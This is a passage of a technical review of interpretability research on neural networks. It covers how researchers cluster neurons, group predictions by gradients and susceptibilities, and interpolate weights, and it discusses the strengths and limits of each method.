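| Digits | Yes | 10 of 10 | 46% | 51% |
| Clothing | No | 10 of 10 | 47% | 50% |
| Clothing | Yes | 10 of 10 | 43% | 50% |
| Photographs | No | 1 of 10 | 52% | 50% |
| Photographs | Yes | 9 of 10 | 46% | 50% |

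A network would beat all 320 of its shuffled copies by chance about once in 321 tries, so most of these results are statistically significant, but the differences are small. In the clothing networks trained without dropout, nearly half of a group's connection strength goes to other groups, compared with half in the shuffled copies. An arbitrary split into four equal groups would give about 75%, so the shuffled copies show most of the same improvement over that. The paper acknowledges that the trained networks are "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Five of the ten photograph networks trained without dropout were less clusterable than every one of their copies.

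The result also depends on the number of groups. Nearly all the digit and clothing networks beat their copies when split into seven or ten groups, but none did when split into two. If these networks had contained two nearly independent halves, the split into two should have found them.

Pruning could have made the networks clusterable by removing mostly connections between groups. To check this, the researchers shuffled only the non-zero weights and left the zeros in place. These copies were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones, so the pattern of zeros contributes to clusterability. The trained networks were even more clusterable, which means that large weights also tend to fall within groups.

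Another control used images of random pixels with random labels. When there were too many images to memorise, the trained networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With only 3,000 images, networks without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten were more clusterable than their copies, by about as much as the networks trained on clothing images. Learning therefore makes networks more clusterable, even when the labels are random and there are no meaningful sub-tasks for the groups to perform. This makes a low n-cut poor evidence that a network has divided a problem into meaningful sub-tasks.

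Filan and colleagues tested a wider range of networks, this time dividing each into 12 groups. Six well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. The results for smaller image networks were less consistent. A mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 was reliably more clusterable than its shuffled copies only when trained with both dropout and pruning, and pruning didn't help the smallest networks become more clusterable than theirs.

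They also made tasks that should reward a division of labour. Each image contained two digits side by side. In one version, the digits were the same and the network had to name them. In the other, the digits were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. A network could solve the addition task by reading each half separately and combining the results. Networks trained on addition had n-cuts further below those of their shuffled copies than networks trained on identical digits did, but the n-cuts themselves were no lower.

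A designer can also train for a low n-cut directly by penalizing the smallest values of λ. In small pruned networks, this reduced the average share of strength leaving a group from 59% to 46% but lowered accuracy on test images by about four percentage points.

### Removing groups of neurons

A group with few outside connections might still have no particular function. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested this by ablation in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They split each group by layer, because early and late layers represent different things. They then switched off the neurons in one piece at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. For comparison, they did the same with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

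They summarised the results in two ways. One ranks each group among its 19 random counterparts and converts the rank to a number p, from 0.025 if the group did the most damage to 0.975 if it did the least. The Fisher statistic is the average of −log p over all groups, which is about 0.98 by chance. The other, the effect measure, is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the damage from removing the group and μ is the average damage from the random sets. It is 1 when they are equal and about 1.05 when the group does 10% more damage. For groups that come from the weights of the whole network, the results were:

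| Network and data | Fisher statistic | Effect measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| Small image network, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 |

The Fisher statistic is above chance in every row, but in three of the five networks the typical group mattered less than a random set of neurons. Both can be true because high ranks raise −log p much more than low ranks lower it. If half the groups did more damage than all their random counterparts and half did less than all of them, the Fisher statistic would be about 1.86. Hod and colleagues conclude that the method finds an unusual number of important groups, and recommend using it to find parts of a network worth examining more closely. That seems right, but it is much weaker than the claim that the network consists of these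 groups.

Even the important groups may not have a distinct function. Suppose a network holds five copies of each of ten useful neurons, and one group contains all five copies of one neuron. Removing that group destroys the neuron's signal, whereas removing five neurons at random usually leaves at least one copy of each. The group does more damage because its neurons are redundant. Comparing the group with a random set of neurons controls for size and layer but not for this redundancy.

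To test whether the neurons in a group respond to similar things, Hod and colleagues generated an image that activated the whole group as strongly as possible. In most of the networks they studied, groups responded more strongly to such images than random sets of neurons did. But in every network tested, removing a group affected performance more evenly across classes than removing a random set did. The neurons in a group therefore appear to respond to shared visual features, but there is little sign that groups specialise in particular classes, such as cats or lorries.

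They also built graphs from the correlations between neurons' activity instead of the weights. The Fisher statistics were similar overall, but on the generated images, correlation gave clearly better groups for the CIFAR-10 network, with effect measures of 1.33 and 1.38, compared with 0.87 and 1.01 for the weights. This is partly expected, since neurons that are active together on real images should be easier to excite together with an artificial one.

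### Neurons with the same inputs and neurons with the same effects

Two methods can produce similar Fisher statistics but different groups. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) compared the groups directly. They trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. They used several measures of similarity to compare every pair of neurons in each layer.

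Upstream measures compare what drives the neurons. One is the size of the covariance between their activities. Another compares how sensitive they are to each input pixel x_p:

Sᵢⱼ = | average of Σ_p (∂hᵢ/∂x_p)(∂hⱼ/∂x_p) |

Downstream measures compare what the neurons affect. One applies the same formula to the network's outputs y_q:

Sᵢⱼ = | average of Σ_q (∂y_q/∂hᵢ)(∂y_q/∂hⱼ) |

The other is the second derivative of the training loss with respect to the two activities. It measures how much the effect of one neuron's activity on the loss depends on the other neuron's activity. Each of the four measures also has a version that stops very active neurons from dominating, which makes eight in all.

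For each measure, Lange and colleagues looked for the groups with the highest modularity score,

Q = Σ_g (e_g − a_g²)

Here e_g is the share of all similarity that lies between neurons within group g, and a_g is the share that involves a neuron in g. If similarity were spread at random, e_g would be expected to equal a_g², so Q is high when neurons resemble others in their group more than they would by chance. Unlike spectral clustering with a fixed k, this method also determines the number of groups, which was rarely above six.

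The upstream measures mostly grouped neurons in similar ways, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones. Training made the two sets of groupings only slightly more alike. Much of the similarity among the downstream groupings was already present in untrained networks, so that similarity can't be evidence of a learned division of labour.

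A network that calculates the sum and difference of two numbers makes it easy to see how the two kinds of grouping can disagree. It has four hidden neurons:

| Neuron | Carries | Contributes to |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x₁ | the sum |
| h₂ | x₁ | the difference |
| h₃ | x₂ | the sum |
| h₄ | x₂ | the difference |

All the weights are 1, except the weight from h₄ to the difference, which is −1. If x₁ and x₂ are independent, either upstream measure gives the groups {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}, one for each input. The downstream measure based on the outputs gives {h₁, h₃} for the sum and {h₂, h₄} for the difference. Both groupings describe the network correctly, but changing how it uses x₁ requires the upstream groups, while disabling subtraction requires the downstream ones.

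The n-cut doesn't distinguish between them either. This network's graph is a ring of eight neurons with equally strong connections, and the best split by input and the best split by output both have an n-cut of 0.5. Spectral clustering would return one of them, or some other cut through the ring, for reasons unrelated to the network's computation.

A neuron's incoming weights determine what it responds to, and its outgoing weights determine what it affects. Grouping neurons by incoming weights can therefore give different groups than grouping them by outgoing weights, and in these networks the two groupings mostly didn't match after training. It therefore seems a mistake to look for one correct partition of a layer. Anyone who claims that some neurons form a module has to specify whether they share inputs, effects or both, and the removal tests measure only effects. The networks were very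 small and the task was simple, so the two groupings might match better in a larger network trained on a more structured task.

Dropout increased Q more than any other training method Lange and colleagues tried, especially for the upstream measures. They had expected it to reduce modularity by spreading each function over more neurons. The number of groups barely changed, but the neurons within each group became near copies of one another. Lange and colleagues suggest that this duplication may also explain why dropout made the networks of Filan and colleagues more clusterable. If so, some of the best results in the shuffling experiments reflect redundant neurons, as in the example with five copies of each neuron.

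### Overlapping groups in language models

A partition puts each neuron in exactly one group, but a neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, let groups overlap. They studied the MLP, a part of each transformer layer that multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get the neurons' activations a, and multiplies these by another matrix W. Each neuron j adds its own vector wⱼ, a column of W, to the model's running total, in proportion to its activation:

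output = Wa = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ

Their method, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF), collects the activations for n tokens as the columns of a matrix A and approximates it by a product:

A ≈ ZY

Each of the k columns of Z represents a group of neurons, with a positive or negative number for how much each neuron contributes to it. Each column of Y lists how strongly each group is present for one token, and these numbers can't be negative. Groups can therefore be added but not subtracted, so they tend to be separate parts instead of corrections to one another.

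The algorithm starts from random matrices and alternates between them. With Y fixed, it sets Z by a regression,

Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. With Z fixed, it multiplies each entry of Y by a non-negative factor that reduces the reconstruction error, so no entry can become negative. It then keeps only the largest 1% of entries in each column of Z, which leaves each group with a small set of neurons. For a column z of Z, the vector Wz is what the group adds to the running total, and Y records the tokens on which the group was present. That gives a researcher a list of examples to label the group from.

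Shafran and colleagues applied this to 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini had written about 20 concepts, usually with 100 groups per layer. GPT-4o-mini then described each group and wrote new sentences that did or didn't fit the description. Over 75% of the groups matched the fitting sentences better than the others. This result was about as good as that of publicly available SAEs and better than that of SAEs with 100 directions trained on the same sentences.

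To compare causal effects, they added each group's vector to the model's activations in a steering test much like the one for mixtures of factor analyzers. They scored the results from 0 to 2 for concept and for fluency. For every group and SAE direction, they tried seven strengths and both signs and kept the best result. SNMF did better than both kinds of SAE at every layer tested in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. It often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a chosen concept.

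The ranking is more impressive than the scores. In Llama, the average combined score for concept and fluency was between 0.10 and 0.45 out of 2, depending on the layer. The comparisons with both kinds of SAE also have problems. The public SAEs were trained on general text, so 100 random directions from them may represent more obscure concepts than groups found in sentences about 20 clear ones. The matched SAEs were trained on the same sentences as SNMF, but 200 sentences is very little for training an SAE. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 SAEs to find usable settings, and describe the training as unstable. So SNMF seems to be the better method when data are scarce, but the experiment doesn't show which is better with plenty of data.

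An experiment on days of the week is more informative about the groups themselves. The groups for the seven days shared some neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the shared neurons raised the logits (the model's scores) for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Adding 1 to a word's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered most of the others. Amplifying Thursday's neurons also raised Wednesday's logit slightly, and amplifying Saturday's raised Sunday's.

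This is a stronger test than removing a group and measuring the drop in accuracy, because it requires predicting which outputs will rise and which will fall. Including other words would make it stronger still. Shafran and colleagues report only the day names, so the shared neurons might represent days of the week, or they might equally promote months, dates and other calendar terms.

They also applied SNMF to its own groups to get broader ones, such as a programming group from groups for JavaScript and Python. In Llama, a broad group promoted 46% of the words that its narrower groups promoted most, compared with 5% for unrelated groups. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and close to 0%. They conclude that the hierarchy is a property of the model, not an artefact of the method. These figures are weaker evidence for that than they seem, because the second factorisation is fitted so that sums of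 the broad groups reconstruct the narrow ones. This makes the broad and narrow groups similar as vectors, and similar vectors tend to promote similar words. A hierarchy built in the same way from arbitrary groups of neurons would be a better control than unrelated groups.

The benchmarks use fewer than 500 groups, far fewer than the thousands of directions in a typical SAE. Shafran and colleagues say that larger factorisations need further engineering. The benchmarks also use a language model as the judge, although its scores agreed well with people's on a sample of 50 (a rank correlation of 0.8).

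A more basic limit is that SNMF chooses its groups from A alone, not W, so it shares the weakness of other methods that look only at activations. In Lange and colleagues' terms, the grouping is upstream, and the researchers then test it downstream. Some other methods do use W, because they cluster pieces of the weight matrices instead of neurons. With SNMF, all the evidence that the model uses the groups has to come from the steering and weekday experiments. The factorisation also would not reveal a group of neurons that rarely fire together but always push the output the same way.

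## Grouping predictions by how they depend on the weights

Two predictions may use the same mechanism even if their activations look different. A language model that continues "3, 4, 5" with "6" and "Monday, Tuesday" with "Wednesday" might use many of the same weights for both, although the activations are far apart because the topics differ. Some researchers therefore group predictions by how they change when the weights change slightly.

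### Clusters of gradients

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, started from a hypothesis about learning. They supposed that a model's abilities come in separate units, or quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. A quantum might retrieve one fact or continue one kind of list. To look for quanta, they developed a method called Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG). The loss for predicting token y after text x is

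ℓ = −log p(y | x)

where p is the probability the model gives to y. The gradient of ℓ has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. QDG works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for each prediction and scale it to length 1.
2. Take the cosine similarity c of every pair of gradients.
3. Convert it to 1 − arccos(c)/π, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.
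4. Apply spectral clustering to the resulting table, as Filan and colleagues did with connections between neurons.

Michaud and colleagues grouped the smallest Pythia model's predictions of 10,000 tokens from The Pile into 400 clusters. They kept only tokens that the model predicted with a probability above 90%, and left out many that it could have copied from earlier in the text.

Many of the clusters were coherent, though not all. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, but when Michaud and colleagues read the examples, they usually found that the predictions also shared a reason. One cluster contained predictions of different tokens, each the next number in a numerical sequence. In a model trained on simple stories, one cluster contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained predictions of nouns that the story had already mentioned.

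The mathematics helps explain why the same token recurs. If a layer multiplies its input v by a matrix W, the gradient with respect to W is δvᵀ, where δ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. For two predictions, the inner product of these gradients is

(δ₁ · δ₂)(v₁ · v₂)

A transformer applies W at every position in the text, so the full expression is a sum of many such products. The first factor compares how changes at that layer would affect the loss, and the second compares activations. Every δ starts from the difference between the model's prediction and the correct token, so two predictions of the same token tend to have similar gradients. Michaud and colleagues excluded the weights that turn tokens into activations and those that turn the final activation into token scores, which probably reduces this effect but can't remove it.

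Gradients can also differ between inputs because of a weight that the network doesn't use. In the version of the two-neuron example where a and b are independent, suppose the last layer computes the score w_a·a + w_b·b, with w_a = 0 and w_b = 1, and training rewards scores with the same sign as b. The gradient is proportional to −(10, 1) when a and b have the same sign and to −(−10, 1) when they don't. The cosine between these is −0.98, so QDG would find two sharply separated groups, although the network handles every input the same way. The entry for w_a is large because changing w_a would have a large effect on the score, even though w_a currently contributes nothing to it. Multiplying each entry by the weight's current value would remove the difference.

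### The assumption of one skill per token

QDG puts each token's prediction in one cluster, which assumes that the prediction relies on one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene, and describe the assumption as "likely unrealistic". They measured the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but for most it improved at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute. They add that sharp drops could be random variation between training runs, and that models might not learn in discrete units at all.

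If a token relies equally on two skills with perpendicular gradients, its cosine with each skill's gradient is 0.71. That gives a similarity of 0.75, halfway between the values for unrelated and identical gradients. QDG must assign the token to one skill or create a third group for the combination, much as a partition of activations must with French words for red. Michaud and colleagues chose confident predictions partly because they expected more of them to be monogenic, so the share of monogenic predictions is probably lower in ordinary text than in their sample.

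They also ran QDG on an artificial task where the assumption holds by construction. The network had learned 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. Each input belonged to exactly one subtask, and the frequency of the i-th subtask was proportional to i^(−1.4). Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different subtasks. But the cluster sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.1, not −1.4.

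Michaud and colleagues cite cluster sizes in the language model as tentative support for their hypothesis. They expected an exponent of −1.08 and measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. QDG was off by 0.3 when the correct exponent was known, so a measurement within 0.16 of the prediction is weak support. Cluster sizes are also an indirect test, and a better one would count how often two inputs from the same subtask end up in the same cluster.

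Michaud and colleagues present the clusters as examples of skills for others to study, and don't claim that the clusters explain any mechanism. This seems right, because similar gradients show that two predictions are sensitive to the same weights, but not what those weights compute.

### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure how predictions depend on one component of the network at a time, such as an attention head (one of several attention units that work in parallel in a layer). They borrow the idea from physics, where a susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a small external field. Here, a small change in the data plays the part of the field:

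1. Mix the original data distribution q with a little of another distribution q′, to get (1 − h)q + hq′. The second distribution could be computer code, or just one token y after one text x.
2. Replace the trained network, which has weights w*, with a cloud of nearby networks. Their probability is proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where L is the average loss. The number nβ sets how strongly the cloud avoids weights with high loss, and γ keeps it close to w*.
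3. For a component C, measure φ_C = L(w) − L(w*) while keeping all other weights at their trained values.
4. Find how fast the average of φ_C over the cloud changes as h increases from zero, and divide by nβ.

Nobody has to retrain the network on the new data. For a single token with loss ℓ, a small h changes the exponent by −nβh(ℓ − L), and the derivative works out as a covariance over the original cloud:

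χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ − L)

Baker and colleagues estimate this by sampling weights with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a small step towards lower loss and adds random noise. They record both losses for each sample. They say researchers have a poor understanding of how the estimates depend on the sampler's settings. Each component also needs its own samples.

Suppose three sampled versions of a head raise the average loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and raise the loss on one token by 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The covariance is about 0.013, so χ is −0.013. Changes that damage the network overall damage this prediction even more, so Baker and colleagues say that the head "expresses" the token. A positive value would mean that the head "suppresses" the token, because changes that raise the average loss tend to make it more likely.

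A positive χ, however, may mean only that the prediction depends on the head less than most predictions do. If the loss on the token had stayed constant in all three samples, χ would be about +0.007, even though the head has no effect on that token. Baker and colleagues later subtract each head's mean over all tokens, but zero then corresponds to an average token, not to one the head doesn't affect.

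Susceptibilities avoid the error that gradients give in the two-neuron example. There, the cloud is symmetric in w_a, so the effects of raising and lowering w_a cancel, and all four inputs get the same value. More generally, if the cloud is roughly Gaussian around a minimum of the loss, the covariance depends on how sharply ℓ curves in the directions in which L curves, not on the gradient of ℓ.

### Known circuits and ablation

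Baker and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with 3 million weights, two layers and eight attention heads per layer. They took 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, made a table with a row for each token and a column for each head, and ran principal component analysis on each layer.

The first component explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. All the heads varied together along it, with word endings mostly at the positive end and word beginnings at the negative end. The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads in the network's induction circuit, which all had positive values, from the other eleven, which had negative values. An induction circuit continues repeated sequences, for example by predicting "cat" after "the cat … the". Earlier studies of this network had identified the same five heads. The same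 split appeared in four separately trained networks.

This is good evidence that susceptibilities can find real parts of a network, since the earlier studies used other methods. The third component partly matched a set of heads that ablation had linked to closing brackets, though Baker and colleagues consider this match less clear. These results validate groups of heads, but they don't directly show that tokens with similar susceptibilities share a mechanism.

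If a negative susceptibility means that a head helps predict a token, removing the head should raise the loss on that token. Yet Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between individual susceptibilities and the change in loss after ablation. They interpret this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information, but one would also expect it if "expression" were the wrong description. The two measures needn't agree closely, because ablation is a much larger change than the sampled ones and other heads may compensate for it. Still, with so little correlation, the ablation results don't support the interpretation of the signs.

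### What a plot can add

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, plotted the susceptibilities of the same small network at several points in training. Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and they reduced these to a picture with UMAP, a method designed to keep each point close to its original neighbours. The picture shows a long, thin shape, which they call the "rainbow serpent", with coloured bands for different kinds of token, such as numbers, word endings and brackets.

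The long, thin shape adds little information, because a cloud with 95% of its variance along one direction will usually look that way. The bands are more interesting because they were barely visible early in training. Wang and colleagues also describe a protrusion made of spaces and line breaks, the "spacing fin", which they interpret as a structure for counting spaces. All four training runs gave similar pictures.

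UMAP can make continuous data look like separate groups, and it distorts both large distances and density. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claims to large features of the plot. They also track the average susceptibilities for each kind of token, which don't depend on UMAP. These averages diverge during training, which supports the claim that heads come to respond differently to different kinds of token. The claim about counting needs further evidence, such as a test of whether changing the relevant heads disrupts predictions that depend on the number of spaces.

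### Hundreds of clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, use UMAP only for illustration and find clusters in the original vectors. They sampled 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of The Pile, which gave 780,000 susceptibility vectors from Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. They first rescaled each component's values and subtracted each token's mean across components, to remove the pattern in which all components move together. Then they applied this procedure:

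1. Connect each vector to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer ones.
2. Choose a random starting point and simulate a walk along the links that occasionally jumps back to the start.
3. Rank the points by how often the walk visits them.
4. Going down the ranking, find the cut-off that gives the lowest conductance, which is essentially one group's term in the n-cut (the share of its link strength that leads outside it).
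5. Discard groups that are too small or that include nearly every point the walk reached. Keep the others, remove the points already covered, and start again.

The procedure found 510 clusters, averaging 976 tokens each, which together cover about 64% of the tokens. Most of the rest lie in a dense central mass where the method finds no separate groups.

Gordon and colleagues sort most of the clusters into grammar, mathematics, code, formatting and fixed phrases. They also looked for SAE directions that match each cluster, as in these examples:

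| Tokens in the cluster | Context | Matching SAE direction |
|---|---|---|
| Asterisk | Multiplication in algebra | Yes |
| Asterisk | Italics in scientific writing | Yes |
| Line break | Legal text with short lines | Yes |
| thus, therefore, hence | After a conjunction | Yes |
| h, u, y, o, w | Variables after a multiplication sign | No |
| to, on, by, in, for | After passive phrases | No |
| is, have, has, are | After a subject | No |

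The method doesn't simply group identical tokens, since it produced two clusters of asterisks, as well as clusters of different variables and of different verbs. But many clusters contain only one distinct token, and on average a cluster is as varied as one made up of two to four equally common tokens. Some grouping by token is expected because, as with gradients, the calculation uses the loss on the correct token.

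The text just before a token could also separate many of these clusters, because algebra and italics look very different. A useful control would be to cluster the same tokens using only the few words around them. If the resulting groups were similar, the original clusters would provide little evidence about how the model makes its predictions.

Gordon and colleagues used a language model to label their clusters and had people review the labels. They then checked the labels against 30 random examples from each of 12 clusters. In seven clusters, over 90% of the examples fitted the theme, and only one cluster fell below 75%. This tests only whether the clusters are coherent.

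### Whether the clusters belong to the model

Gordon and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to think that the clusters reflect the model as well as the data. They describe text as a combination of modes, patterns that link kinds of context to kinds of next token. For example, one mode might distinguish sentences followed by a capitalised word from sentences followed by a line break. The vector of a token's susceptibilities is then

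χ(x, y) = Σ s_αβ(x, y) χ_αβ − χ̄

where s_αβ measures how strongly a pair of modes explains why y follows x, χ_αβ is the model's response to that pair, and χ̄ is a constant. The first factor depends only on the data and the second on the model. If the model doesn't respond to a pattern, χ_αβ is close to zero and the pattern disappears from the sum.

This partly answers Apollo Research's argument that clusters of activations may reflect regularities in the data that the model ignores. However, calculating the modes would require knowing the true probabilities of all possible text, so Gordon and colleagues can only conjecture which mode produces a given cluster. Several modes may also combine to produce one cluster.

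Gordon and colleagues also repeated the analysis with plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights instead of a cloud that depends on the loss. This gave 288 clusters, which were smaller on average, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer fell into separate clusters. So the shape of the loss affects the result. But they accept that they have no clear measure of cluster quality, and finding more clusters doesn't make the clusters more accurate. Running the procedure on vectors with shuffled entries would show how many clusters it finds when there is no structure.

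The comparison with larger models is also mixed. Groups of tokens that form clusters in Pythia-14M have a conductance clearly below 1 in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, compared with about 1 for random groups. But doing better than random groups is a weak test, and shared patterns in the data could explain the result, because all the models learned from The Pile. When Gordon and colleagues repeated the clustering on the larger models, they found fewer clusters, with 358 in the 31-million-weight model and between 241 and 311 in the others. They suggest that sampling and measuring distances become harder as models grow. This is plausible, but it means the number of clusters isn't a good estimate of how many patterns a model has learned.

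Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a matching SAE direction. A match had to be unusually active on the cluster's tokens in at least 80% of the examples tested. Most matches were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other clusters. The SAEs came from the larger Pythia-70M because none were available for Pythia-14M.

A match between two methods that use such different information might mean that both detect something real, but the test is biased towards clusters of a single token. Susceptibilities describe how the model predicts y before reading it, while the test measures SAE activity at y's position, after the model has read it. An SAE direction that only detects asterisks could therefore match a cluster of asterisks, however the model predicted them. Gordon and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the match rate, because several SAE directions are usually active on a token but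 each token can belong to only one cluster.

### Letting a prediction use several units

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, return to gradients and drop the assumption of one skill per token. They trained a three-layer transformer on 300 examples to write numbers in words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". For each prediction e and each stage of training t, they calculated

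P(e, t) = Λ_t ⟨∇ℓ_e, ∇L⟩

separately for each layer, where Λ_t is the total learning rate over that stage. This estimates how much training on all the examples reduced the loss on e at that stage. They then approximated P by a sum of units:

P(e, t) ≈ Σ_q a_q(e) ρ_q(t)

Here a_q(e) is 1 if prediction e uses unit q and 0 otherwise, and ρ_q(t) shows when the network learned the unit. A prediction can use any number of units. The method adds units one at a time until the next would explain too little. It produced 13 units with one threshold and 22 in a finer version, so the number of units depends partly on the researchers' choice.

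Minniti and colleagues built a smaller network from the 13 units and trained it to reproduce how each layer of the original changes the activations. When both networks received the correct preceding words, their top predictions matched 84.7% of the time. Deleting the messages between units severely damaged the smaller network, which shows that it uses the units, but not that the original does. Minniti and colleagues say that researchers still need to check whether such interventions reflect mechanisms in the original, and whether the same units appear in repeated training runs.

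They also wrote a short program for naming numbers, turned it into a network of units, and trained an ordinary transformer to imitate that network's internal steps. This training raised the transformer's accuracy from 84.9% to 94.7%, so the program's structure was clearly useful for training. But without this guidance, the transformer's layers didn't match the program's steps in the same way. The gain is therefore not evidence that ordinary training produces that structure.

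A related experiment used artificial logic tasks that the network could learn either directly or by building on simpler tasks. Changing how often each task appeared changed the order in which the network learned them, and the results suggested that it built on simpler tasks in one case and learned tasks directly in the other. If so, two networks can perform the same tasks with different units, so a good description of the tasks won't identify the units.

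Changing the weights of the original network would be a more direct test, but the result of a small change is partly guaranteed. If g_i and g_j are the gradients for two predictions, moving the weights a small distance ε along g_j changes the loss on prediction i by about

ε(g_i · g_j)

Predictions in a QDG cluster will therefore get worse together simply because QDG grouped them by the similarity of their gradients. Gradients at the trained weights don't determine the effects of larger weight changes, so those changes could be more informative. Removing the weights that a cluster appears to share would provide much better evidence of a shared mechanism if it disrupted new predictions of the same kind and left others intact.

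## Moving the weights along a chosen line

A gradient gives the effect of a very small change to the weights. To study larger changes, researchers choose a direction d, which is a vector with one entry per weight, and run the network at

θ + αd

for a range of values of α, where θ is the list of weights they start from. This is a sweep. It produces a curve for anything they can measure, such as the loss or how often a chatbot flatters its users. A sweep is an intervention, so a change in the curve shows that the output depends on the weights along d. It is harder to say whether d has anything to do with how the network normally works.

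### From initial to trained weights

The earliest sweeps ran from a network's random initial weights θ₀ to its trained weights θ₁:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, measured the training loss along this line for seven kinds of model. In most of them the loss fell smoothly from start to finish, and checking 200 points for one digit classifier revealed no small bumps. The two exceptions were an image network, which had a low, wide bump near the start, and a generative model, which had a second minimum with high loss that training had gone around. Goodfellow et al. concluded that these tasks were "relatively easy to optimize".

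However, training doesn't follow the straight line, which nobody can draw until training has finished. In *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021) also found many networks for which the loss rises somewhere along the line. They trained small classifiers on images of digits and clothing and kept those that reached a low training loss. With plain gradient descent and learning rates (step sizes) of 0.03 or less, the loss never rose along the line. At a learning rate of 1, it rose for 71% of the networks. With the Adam algorithm, a learning rate of 0.03 and batch normalisation, which standardises activations during training, it rose for all 24. All these networks had trained successfully, so a rise in the loss along the line doesn't mean that training was difficult.

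Lucas and colleagues also prove a condition under which squared-error loss has to fall. As α increases, the network's output on an example traces a curve that ends at the target. If the curve turns by less than 90° in total, the output can never move away from the target, because the curve would have to turn by at least 90° to return to it.

They also drew lines to the same trained network from random starting points that it had never passed through in training. The loss behaved much as it did on the line from the real starting point. We can therefore learn very little from the curve about the route this network took or what it learned on the way.

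Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, asked whether the shape of the curve at least predicts how well the network performs on new images. They changed one aspect of training at a time, mostly in a network called ResNet-18:

| Change in training | Loss along the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a network trained on ImageNet | Falls throughout | Better |
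| Use less training data | Falls throughout | Worse |
| Raise weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | Becomes flat, with a sudden drop near the end | Better |
| Raise weight decay further | Still flat, with a sudden drop near the end | Worse |

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero during training. The same shape goes with better accuracy in one row and worse accuracy in another, so the shape isn't a reliable guide to accuracy. Lucas and colleagues had suggested that bumps appear when the weights move a long way, but Vlaar and Frankle found exceptions.

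The long flat stretch is common in larger image networks, as Frankle (2020) reported in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler explanation than a sudden gain in the network's abilities near the end of the line. Suppose the initial weights are close to zero and only the last of r layers has biases, which are constants added to the score of each class. At a point α on the line, each layer's weights are about α times their trained values. The part of the output that depends on the input passes through all r layers, so it shrinks to about α^r of its trained size, while the biases shrink only to α of theirs.

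For example, in a trained network with eight layers, the input might raise the correct class's score by 10 while the biases raise another class's score by 1. At α = 0.5, the input adds 10/256, or about 0.04, and the biases add 0.5, so the wrong class wins. The correct class overtakes it only at α ≈ 0.72, compared with 0.32 in a three-layer network. When the researchers made the biases shrink at the same rate as the rest of the output, the flat stretch in the error curve became much shorter. Much of the curve's shape therefore comes from how the line scales the weights, not from how the trained network classifies images.

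### One function, many sets of weights

An even simpler network shows why the size of an effect in a sweep can be misleading:

y = w₂ · relu(w₁x)

The function relu replaces negative numbers with zero, so y = w₁w₂x when x and both weights are positive. The weights (1, 10) and (10, 1) then compute the same function, y = 10x. Adding 1 to w₁ doubles the first network's output to 20x but raises the second network's output by only 10%, to 11x.

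The two networks compute the same function, so their difference in sensitivity can't reflect a difference in what they compute. We therefore can't infer from a sweep with fixed-size steps that w₁ matters more in the first network. We also can't rank two directions in one network by how much the output changes per unit step, because each weight has its own arbitrary scale. A flat curve isn't evidence that a weight is unused, since a step of 1 is tiny compared with a weight of 1,000.

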